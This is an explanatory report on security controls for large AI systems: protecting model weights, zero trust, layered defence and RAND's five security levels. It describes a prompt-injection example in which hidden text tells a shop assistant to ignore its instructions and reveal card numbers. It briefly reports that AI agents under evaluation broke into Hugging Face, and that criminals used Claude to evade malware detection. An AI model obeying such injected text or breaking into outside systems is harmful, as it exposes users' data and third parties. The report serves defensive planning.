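# Security assurance for large-scale AI systems: logical, physical and application controls

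## What is security assurance, and what does it protect in a large AI system?

Security assurance is the work of gathering evidence that an organisation's security controls exist, operate as intended and enforce its stated policy. In a large AI system, those controls have a lot to protect. Developers train the biggest models on thousands of specialised chips, often in several data centres, and then sell access to the models over the internet. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model.

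Security specialists classify failures by which of three properties they breach: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something; a thief who copies a model breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without permission. An attacker can breach it without stealing anything, for example by slipping false records into training data so that the finished model misbehaves when given a particular signal. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. These properties can conflict. Cutting a model off from every network would greatly improve confidentiality, but a company that sells online access to the model cannot do this. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, treats the need for constant online availability as a constraint on how far a developer can isolate a commercial model.

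A control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits a security failure. A locked door is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve each copy of a file. Assurance is the separate job of checking whether controls work, such as whether the lock holds and whether people follow the rule. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande describe security assurance at Google as an effort to reach high confidence that its controls and architecture "accurately mediate and enforce our security policies". They compare it to quality assurance in manufacturing, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and the processes that make them. Several teams at Google share the work, including those that scan for known flaws and those that stage mock attacks.

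Some organisations use the term more narrowly. AWS's *Security perspective*, a guidance document that Amazon's cloud business now keeps for historical reference, defines security assurance as checking measures against regulatory and compliance requirements. A system can pass such a check and still be insecure. For example, an auditor may correctly certify that a company has a firewall while an intruder is using a route around it.

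### The parts of the system and what each one holds

An organisation cannot protect assets it has not listed, so Grzelak and colleagues put an asset inventory near the start of any assurance programme. For the model itself, RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an interface, and deployment on another organisation's premises. Training data stores come before these environments, and saved copies of the model sit between them.

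**Training data.** A model is trained on a collection of text, code, images or other material. According to Grzelak and colleagues, changing that material can alter the model as much as changing the code alters an ordinary program, and the change is harder to catch. Programmers have established ways to review each other's code, but no comparable routine exists for a dataset with billions of entries, many of them from the open web. Grzelak and colleagues recommend tamper-evident records of each dataset's origin and contents. Much of the material is public, so for that part integrity matters more than secrecy.

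**The training cluster.** Thousands of chips process the data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Those models are old now, but the difference still explains why weights are attractive to steal, since a thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer that from the weights.

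The chips are themselves a target because intruders can use them to mine cryptocurrency. The weights may also move between buildings during training. Sandia Lab News (2025) described how three laboratories trained a single model together. Each laboratory kept its data on site, and at every phase the software sent updated weights between the sites and averaged them.

**Stored checkpoints.** Training software regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Developers encrypt these files, so the encryption keys must also be protected. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable of its time, fills terabytes, but its key is short enough to write on a slip of paper. RAND points out that even a comprehensively secure system can lose its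 weights if less protected copies exist elsewhere.

Researchers need source code and a lot of know-how to load, adjust and test trained models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as an asset in its own right. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months because algorithms improved, so a stolen technique can save a competitor years. Techniques are also harder to contain than model weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and they can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see.

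**Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for the company's own work, and so do agents, which are models with tools for acting on other systems. The exposed assets include anything an agent can reach, such as source code, internal documents and passwords. AWS advises companies to give each agent its own identity instead of a copy of an employee's, because the employee's account probably has far more permissions than the task requires.

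Most customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another, and never receive the model itself. Users' data enters the system through the API. Google has a control for prompts and logs, separate from the one for training data, to keep their use within what users have consented to. The API does not give customers the model's weights, but an attacker who sends enough queries may be able to partly reconstruct the model from its responses. Grzelak and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how fast each customer can send queries.

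**A customer's own premises.** Some customers cannot send their data out, so they run the model on their own premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer that it had moved to a classified network. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models for customers' data centres, including "air-gapped" ones with no outside connection. In these deployments, the developer's most valuable files are in a building that the customer controls, alongside data that the customer wants to keep from the developer. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes a partly technical answer that combines confidential computing, in which code and data run inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, with attestation, in which the hardware provides signed proof of its identity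 and the software it is running.

### Why one wall stopped being enough

A perimeter is the boundary at which a system checks access. For decades, the perimeter in ordinary IT was usually a firewall around the office network. People outside had to prove who they were, while people inside could reach many files and machines with few further checks.

*Zero Trust Architecture*, by the US standards agency NIST, gives two reasons this arrangement stopped working. Companies added cloud services, remote staff and branch offices until no single boundary enclosed everything they owned. And an attacker who got past the boundary could move from machine to machine with little to stop them, which specialists call lateral movement. AI developers have both problems. For example, McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI built the research supercomputers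 that train its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a boundary around OpenAI's own offices would have left the most valuable machines outside.

A zero-trust system authenticates and authorises every request, including those from inside the organisation's own network, because an attacker may already be there. The approach grew out of earlier efforts to rely less on defending the network edge. The US Department of Defense worked on securing individual transactions instead, and in 2004 an industry group called the Jericho Forum publicised the idea of "de-perimeterization". John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

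NIST describes the mechanism as having two parts. When a person or program requests a resource, a policy decision point decides whether to allow access based on the requester's identity, the device and its condition, the time, and the location. A policy enforcement point then opens or blocks the connection. The system checks each request separately, even if it approved an earlier one, and grants only the access the task needs. In effect, many small perimeters, each close to the resource it protects, replace the single large one.

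NIST presents zero trust as a set of principles rather than a product, and expects most organisations to run it alongside older perimeter defences. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later NIST guide, documents example systems that the agency worked on with 24 collaborators. Even under zero trust, an attacker with stolen credentials can look like a legitimate user, and one who subverts the decision point, which grants or denies access, controls access to every resource it governs.

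Because any control can fail, defence in depth uses several layers so that one failure does not expose the asset. The number of layers needed depends on the attacker. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers against criminal syndicates and insiders, and eight against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. But a layer helps only if it is on the route the attacker takes. RAND warns that heavy spending on software defences does not make up for a gap in physical security or for an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

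OpenAI used the term in August 2026, a month after agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it was raising security standards in the environments where it trains and evaluates models, at great cost and with delays to research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) listed some of the changes. The company removed vulnerable shared services, which closes off routes between machines. It cut standing privileges, the permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them, so a hijacked account can do less. It also expanded its security logs and invested in models that continuously probe the boundaries with simulated attacks. The probing is a form of assurance because it tests whether the other measures would stop a real attack.

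### Three layers, and one request that crosses them

The controls on an AI system fall into three broad kinds. Logical controls use software and cryptography to restrict who and what can reach systems and data. They include identities, permissions, network rules, keys and logs. Physical controls cover buildings, equipment, cabling, the signals hardware gives off and the people who can touch it. Application controls govern the AI product, including what goes into the model, what comes out and which tools it may use.

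Organisations divide these controls differently. AWS has an infrastructure layer, an identity and data layer, and an AI application layer. Microsoft uses the AI platform, the AI application, and monitoring and response, while OpenAI has spoken of information security, governance and physical infrastructure. The same measure can therefore fall under different headings. For example, Microsoft places encryption of stored data under the platform, while AWS places it under identity and data. As a result, two companies that both claim to protect "every layer" may mean different things.

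AWS gives a worked example of how the kinds of control combine. The example is hypothetical and uses AWS's own products, but the sequence also holds for other suppliers. Suppose a shop runs an AI assistant and a customer types what looks like a routine question. The message contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions because the writer is the chief executive and wants to see every credit card number. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in text that a model reads and may obey.

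Logical controls are the first to apply to a request. The customer has to log in with more than a password. A firewall admits traffic only along approved paths and rejects some known attack patterns, and permissions determine which models and data the account can use. Microsoft also recommends a gateway that limits the number of requests and rejects malformed ones. These controls do little to stop a registered customer whose attack is in the wording of the question.

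The first application control is a filter that checks the prompt for signs of injection. If the filter misses them, the prompt goes to a model running on a chip in a data centre. The physical controls there, such as guards and visitor logs, keep strangers away from the machine but don't inspect prompts. On AWS's servers, the hardware is also meant to keep the company's own operators out of customers' workloads.

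If the trick works and the model tries to query the payments database, a second application control denies the call because the assistant has permission to read only the product catalogue. This control runs outside the model and does not depend on the model's decisions. If someone has set the permission wrongly, the logical layer provides another barrier. The assistant's account may lack the key that decrypts the card numbers, and any database password that the attacker captures soon expires.

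As the answer returns to the user, application controls compare it with approved sources and remove card numbers. A firewall checks outgoing traffic for forbidden destinations and unusual volumes, and logs of the whole exchange feed an alarm system. AWS notes that the comparison with approved sources detects card numbers the model has invented, but it relies on the rule that blocked the query to stop real ones being taken from a connected database. Grzelak and colleagues likewise rank firm limits on what a model can do above filters on what it writes. An assistant with no access to the payments database cannot reveal its contents, whatever the prompt, but a filter has to recognise each new way of disguising them.

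## Why is AI said to need stricter security than ordinary IT?

People who want stricter security for AI usually point to its scale, since developers spend billions on models, run them in many data centres and serve hundreds of millions of people. They argue that a model's value lies in files that a thief can copy, that nobody can undo the theft, and that the thief can remove the safeguards. A larger operation, they say, also gives attackers more ways in, and one flaw can affect a very large number of users. They also argue that much of the harm falls on the public, so a firm that protects only its own interests spends too little on security, and that attackers now use AI as well.

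Writers give different reasons for stricter AI security and call for different amounts of it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) called the US approach "dangerously inadequate" at a time when Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting US AI companies. Security teams at Google and Microsoft mostly recommend extending familiar practices.

### A file that a thief can copy and keep

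The argument for stricter security starts with model weights. In 2024, OpenAI said it protects them because they embody the algorithms, data and computing power that went into them, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Building an equally good model requires all three, while someone who steals the weights needs little more than computers to run them.

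Building a model has become much more expensive since RAND published its cost figures in 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). That sum covers more than training, so it is not the cost of one model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the research and development behind today's model weights at "billions of dollars".

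The cost of making a model is a poor measure of the owner's loss if it is stolen, though, because the owner still has the original. The owner loses exclusivity, which competitors may soon end anyway. RAND also expects the size of the files to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

A leaked AI model cannot be recalled once strangers have saved it on their own machines, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card and a company can change a stolen password. RAND cites one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024.

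The thief also escapes the developer's controls. Prompt filters and misuse monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is carried in the weights, but a short, inexpensive round of further training can remove its effect. A stolen model would then be much like an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. A 2026 CBS News article on such models is headlined *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

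The harm from losing a model's safeguards depends on what the model can do. Theft of a model that can't help with anything dangerous is a commercial problem for its owner, but if the model can break into computer systems by itself, the thief can use it to attack others.

### More ways in, and more people behind each flaw

Developers now describe their computing capacity in units of electrical power. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* reported that Anthropic had agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX for more than ten gigawatts of new capacity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, ten gigawatts would run five to ten million chips.

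Anthropic's computing agreements, and the three major cloud platforms through which customers can also reach Claude, involve buildings, technicians and administrators that the company does not directly control. Published totals for its spending commitments differ widely. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a headline figure of $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The SpaceX agreement alone could be worth tens of billions of dollars over three years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

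The risk of losing a model could grow with the number of sites that hold a full copy. If each site has a 1% chance of a successful break-in each year, independently of the others, the yearly risk is 1% with one site and 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20. Real sites are not independent, because they often run the same software. A single flaw in that software might expose every site, though repairing it might also protect them all.

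Attackers can also get in through shared software. Grzelak and colleagues point to the open-source libraries developers use to build models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, because a weakness in one can expose every system that depends on it. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so a researcher who downloads an untrusted model may let in an attacker.

But size also helps the defender. Grzelak and colleagues find assurance simpler for models in the cloud, which have centralised security and dedicated response teams, than for models spread across customers' devices. A company with twenty well-run sites may be safer than one with a single neglected office. The important figures are how many places hold a usable copy of the model and how many people can reach it, and neither has to grow as fast as electricity use.

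Scale more directly affects the number of people a flaw can harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. A fault that affects one in 100,000 of those users each week would affect 7,000 people. Gekker and colleagues add that a single model may now support a company's customer service, software development and data analysis. Compromising that model could affect all three, whereas the damage was limited to one application when a model served only one.

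Agents increase the potential harm because they act with a user's permissions. Grzelak and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages someone's email and reads a message containing hidden instructions. A model that only summarises messages would produce a bad summary, but the agent might forward private information or delete important data. Other systems would treat those actions as the user's own.

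Attacks on ordinary IT can also affect many organisations at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another case, an attacker took data from thousands of organisations through a single supplier. Both companies sold software as an online service, and any company that does so can expose its customers in this way.

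### Who pays for a theft?

AI companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models. RAND adds a second reason, the security and interests of the wider public. Gekker and colleagues explain that the market provides too little of this protection because each added layer of security costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

In an example with invented numbers, a control costs $200 million and cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the firm $1 billion and the public $10 billion.

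- The firm's expected gain is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million. That is less than the price, so it declines.
- The expected gain to the firm and the public together is 0.05 × $11 billion = $550 million, which is $350 million more than the price.

The firm could make this choice even if it had plenty of money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and $200 million is less than 0.2% of that. The firm declines because most of the return would go to other people. It would still buy an equally effective control for less than $50 million, so the premise implies that firms will underspend on the most expensive layers, not that they will neglect security in general.

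The result depends heavily on the numbers. The firm would buy the $200 million control if it expected a theft to cost it more than $4 billion, since 5% of that is $200 million. Four billion dollars is about a quarter of the $16.286 billion in revenue that EconoTimes gives for Anthropic's first half of 2026. A developer that feared losing that much business would buy the control without outside pressure. The public's loss is even harder to estimate. It might be close to zero if anyone can already download an equally capable model, or far above $10 billion if the stolen model can do great damage.

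Anthropic warned investors in the October 2026 filing for its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could harm the public and cause losses beyond insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes the filing's phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies include remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not estimates of probability.

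Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Those standards protect financial systems and communications, so theft of the software could hurt bank customers who have never used either company's products.

One remedy is to make the firm pay for the public's losses. In the example, that would raise its expected gain to $550 million, and it would buy the control. But liability works only up to the amount that the firm and its insurers can pay, so the warning about insurance matters. Competition weakens the incentive to buy such controls, because Gekker and colleagues expect firms to hold back on security that they think would put them at a disadvantage. Many supporters of the argument share the view of Anne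 Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, whom Mehta quotes as saying that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Several of those supporters have an interest in the answer. Some of Gekker's co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclosed that their recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check the work for the effects of this conflict of interest. The economic reasoning doesn't depend on who presents it, but claims about how much extra security the public interest requires call for more caution.

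### Attackers with the same tools

Anthropic found in September 2026 that investigators can no longer infer an intruder's resources from the sophistication of the attack. A political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each attacked multiple victims with Claude's help, in campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected.

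Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what people do with its own models. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence of AI being used in real attacks, but they draw on analyses by AI companies, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Defenders have AI too, and Gekker and colleagues describe it reviewing code and spotting unusual activity faster than human analysts can.

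Every organisation connected to the internet faces these attackers, so their use of AI is a reason for better security everywhere. AI developers have a further reason, because a theft could give attackers the developers' most capable models. Anthropic could disrupt the operations it found because they depended on its service. None of the hacking cases involved its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against such use. Someone who stole the weights of those models could remove the safeguards, and Anthropic could not cut off their access by closing an account.

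### How much of the argument is about scale?

The table compares AI developers with three other kinds of organisation that have strong reasons to take security seriously.

| Premise | What it mainly depends on | Bank | Cloud provider | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value sits in files that a thief can copy | Value | Partly: customer records are files, but a copied ledger moves no money | Yes, in its customers' files | Partly: designs are files, but fuel is not |
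| Theft is permanent and safeguards come off | Capability | Leaked records stay leaked, but have no safeguards to strip | As for a bank, unless it hosts AI models | Leaked designs stay leaked; police may recover stolen material |
| More sites, staff and suppliers mean more ways in | Scale | Yes | Yes, often more so | Less: few sites, though many suppliers |
| One flaw reaches many users, and agents act for them | Scale, agents' permissions and opacity | Yes, for its own customers | Yes | No mass of users, though an accident can affect a region |
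| The public bears much of the harm | Capability | Yes, if a failure spreads to other banks | Yes, if vital services depend on it | Yes, very strongly |
| Attackers use AI | The attackers' capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how it will behave. This opacity makes flaws harder to find before users encounter them, whether the operation is large or small.

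None of the premises applies only to AI, but that doesn't refute the argument, because banks, cloud providers and nuclear plants also protect themselves more strictly than an ordinary office does. A frontier model that can do serious harm is unusual because it is both dangerous and easy to copy. Nuclear fuel is dangerous too, but it is heavy and a thief has to carry it past guards, while customer records are easy to copy but don't give the thief a system that can plan an attack.

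Scale therefore matters less than the argument's name suggests. A laboratory with fifty employees and one highly dangerous model would need to protect it strictly, while a company that used millions of chips to recommend films would mostly need to keep its service running and its customers' data private.

### "Ordinary security done well"

Many practitioners doubt that AI needs special treatment. Microsoft's guidance on assessing AI systems starts from the fact that they run on traditional IT. Microsoft adapted its list of controls from ISO 27001, a general international standard for managing information security, and tells organisations without a working security programme to build one before attempting the AI assessment. Grzelak and colleagues likewise find that AI assurance often means extending practices already common in software, and that its principles "are not new".

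Recent failures give this objection some support. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in March 2026 someone at Anthropic mistakenly made public the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The criminal who searched 1.8 million apps was looking for passwords that should never have been in them. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. On this view, talk of military-grade protection distracts companies from mistakes they already know how to prevent.

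Supporters of stricter security can accept most of this. Gekker and colleagues themselves want the field to reuse proven methods and develop new ones only where AI creates risks that the old ones miss. One such risk is that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a handful of successful tests proves less than it would for ordinary software. Another is that an agent can pick up hostile instructions from the plain-language description of a tool. In 2024 OpenAI asked for AI-specific additions to existing audit standards, and such additions would fill gaps like these.

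The better reply is about how much security is enough. Microsoft asks each organisation to rate a control by the business impact of not having it, and lets the organisation accept the risk. This is sensible when the organisation bears the loss. But in the example of the $200 million control, a firm could follow this method correctly and still leave the public exposed to a loss ten times its own. The objection therefore works much better against the claim that AI needs a different kind of security than against the claim that some AI needs more of it.

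### Which operators the argument covers

All six premises apply to a company that keeps a frontier model's weights secret and sells access to the model. They apply most strongly to unreleased models that are more capable than anything on the market. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers identify the internal models that pose more risk than their best public one and hold those models to a stricter standard by default. Arnold's title also covers only "high-risk" models.

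The case for stricter security also applies to anyone besides the developer who holds a usable copy of the model, such as a cloud company or a customer that runs it on its own premises. A thief gains just as much from stealing one of these copies as from stealing the developer's.

Most businesses only send requests to someone else's model, so they have no weights to lose and the premises about theft don't apply to them. They still have to protect their own data and limit what their agents may do, and how strict their controls are should depend on how they use AI. Microsoft suggests treating an AI system as critical if it handles sensitive personal data, supports services such as water or power, or could cause physical injury. An off-the-shelf model with no other input usually warrants less concern. Microsoft's sample ratings for ordinary organisations rate model extraction as likely but low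 in impact, though that impact rating would be hard to justify for a frontier developer.

RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of an open-weight model, since anyone can download it, but it wants developers to consider the risks before they publish. Developers must still stop outsiders from tampering with the model before release. Open-weight models also weaken the case for guarding closed models that are no better, since a thief would gain little by stealing one.

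The right level of security is hardest to choose for a new model that nobody has yet tested for dangerous abilities. RAND raises the possibility of applying strict measures by default until someone has assessed the risk. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security that can stop a state attacker would slow research a lot, so applying it to every model they train would be a heavy burden for developers.

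## Which attackers must an AI system withstand?

Even a developer that wants strict protection for a model has to decide which attackers to protect it from. Measures that stop a hobbyist do little against an intelligence service, but defending against an intelligence service would waste a lot of money if only hobbyists were interested. People in the field now commonly discuss this choice using the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND set out in 2024.

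The study covers the theft of model weights and leaves out many other attacks, including poisoned training data and most prompt injection, so the levels don't measure how safe a product is for its customers. Interviews with 32 experts were a primary source. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. The other two specialised in insider threats, meaning harm by people or software agents that already have legitimate access.

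### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies operations by the people, time and money behind them, using five classes called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). The same group can therefore fall into different classes, depending on how much effort it puts into a target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
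|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; stronger groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with state backing | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
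| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Insiders are hard to place on this scale because a disgruntled researcher has less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND puts both in OC3 because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company that defends well against outside criminals but ignores the threat from its own staff has therefore not reached SL3.

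OC4 and OC5 operations differ mostly in how much priority the attacking state gives them. Each of the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to guess how much a foreign government wants its model.

RAND next listed 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are familiar from ordinary IT: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The others are unusual access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

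RAND usually listed an attack route because it had evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. It made exceptions for some AI-specific routes that most experts considered new but likely, and for a few advanced ones that several experts said states had used, though there was no public evidence of this.

The experts then helped to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly reflects the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, and stealing them may take several such steps. An attacker who tries repeatedly has a better chance than the score suggests. For example, if each operation had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent operations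 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for at least one of the two state classes. A company preparing only for the criminals and insiders on the scale could ignore these eight.

### What each level adds

Each level corresponds to one class of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route that the defence blocks. For instance, if a route scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists in repeated consultations with the experts.

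- **SL1** can probably stop amateurs (OC1).
- **SL2** can probably stop most professionals who are looking for easy targets (OC2).
- **SL3** can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- **SL4** can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations (OC4).
- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5).

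The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, including hardware that could run a large model without ever releasing its weights. Developers would probably also need help from national security agencies.

The levels are cumulative, and the table shows some of the main measures each one adds. Staff vetting is listed under physical controls because it concerns the people who can reach the equipment.

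| Level | Logical controls | Physical controls | Application controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Login with more than a password; access logs; basic encryption of weights | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data centre | None specific to AI |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; managed encryption keys; monitoring for stray copies | Guarded data centres; visitor logs; office cameras and alarms | A private instruction placed before each user's prompt; training on examples of known attacks |
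| SL3 | A few central stores; interfaces that make copying difficult; two people to approve sensitive code | Two locked or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines; regular sweeps; background checks | Detection and blocking of hostile queries; limits on queries per account |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing | No phones or laptops near the machines; no entry for one or two people without further approval; stricter vetting | Screening of outputs; small random changes to outputs |
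| SL5 | A fully isolated network or purpose-built hardware; no recovery of lost keys | Armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent device inspections; protection for key staff | Response times that reveal nothing about the weights |

Some requirements become stricter from level to level. At SL1 a company has two weeks to install software updates on its devices, or a month in difficult cases. At SL3 it has two days for critical security updates on personal devices and seven for those on production systems. The security team may be one person at SL1, but at SL3 it has at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. At SL4 it has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience with capable state hackers.

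The application column lists the fewest measures, and RAND considers them less reliable than most of the others because the field is young. The column is short partly because the study covers only theft, so a developer could implement every measure in the table and still sell an assistant that follows instructions hidden in a customer's email.

General security frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, have tended to move away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND warns that companies can then differ widely on what counts as secure, which is a problem when the public shares the risk. Fixed levels give governments and developers a common reference, but a company may meet every requirement on the list and still neglect a weakness of its own that the list doesn't cover. RAND therefore describes its lists as benchmarks for calibration, not as a complete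 standard or a compliance regime.

The scale also doesn't determine which level a model needs. Someone still has to judge how dangerous the model is and who would try to steal it.

### Two, four and eight layers

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if an attacker completely defeated all the others. The number rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker and the security community haven't yet found or fixed. A state with a large stock of zero-days can expect to get through some layers, so the defender needs others that those flaws don't affect.

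The protection that several layers give together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of four layers fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 attacks.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a shared cause defeats all four at once. For example, an attacker might take over the account of an administrator who manages every layer. The chance of total failure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, roughly 100 times as high as before.

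Adding more layers barely reduces this risk. Going from four layers to eight lowers the chance only from 1.01% to 1.00%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Reducing the chance of the shared cause to 0.1% would lower the total for four layers to about 0.11%. A developer with four layers might therefore do better to give them separate administrators and suppliers than to add a fifth.

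RAND asks reviewers to test each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. This demanding rule should catch weak layers, but it is less suited to finding shared causes of failure, since four layers can each pass their own test and still depend on the same administrator. The figures two, four and eight came from consulting experts, not from a formula, so they are better read as how much redundancy the experts wanted than as a calculated safety margin.

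### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain to protect against weak attackers, and they disagreed about the details of SL3. They also disagreed about whether the protection against strong attackers intended at SL4 and SL5 is possible at all. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

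Experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. RAND argues that better interfaces would ease the conflict, since researchers could then work on a model without being able to copy it.

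Limits on how much data may leave a system that holds weights caused a "heated debate". Supporters said the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. More generally, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that the experts expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

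The experts strongly agreed that insiders were a major risk, and they overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in 2024. They agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which ones improve security most. RAND therefore offers limited help to a company that can't afford everything at a given level and has to decide what to buy first.

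Expert scoring has advantages for this problem. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. A count of publicly known attacks would therefore underestimate what states can do, and people with inside experience can partly correct for that. The experts also all answered the same precisely worded question, and RAND discarded claims that contradicted the record, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't use a route that members of that class had already used.

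But the scores summarize expert opinion and aren't measured probabilities. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of that opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The scores can support a rough ranking, such as judging a route harder for criminals than for states, but a route that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 2.

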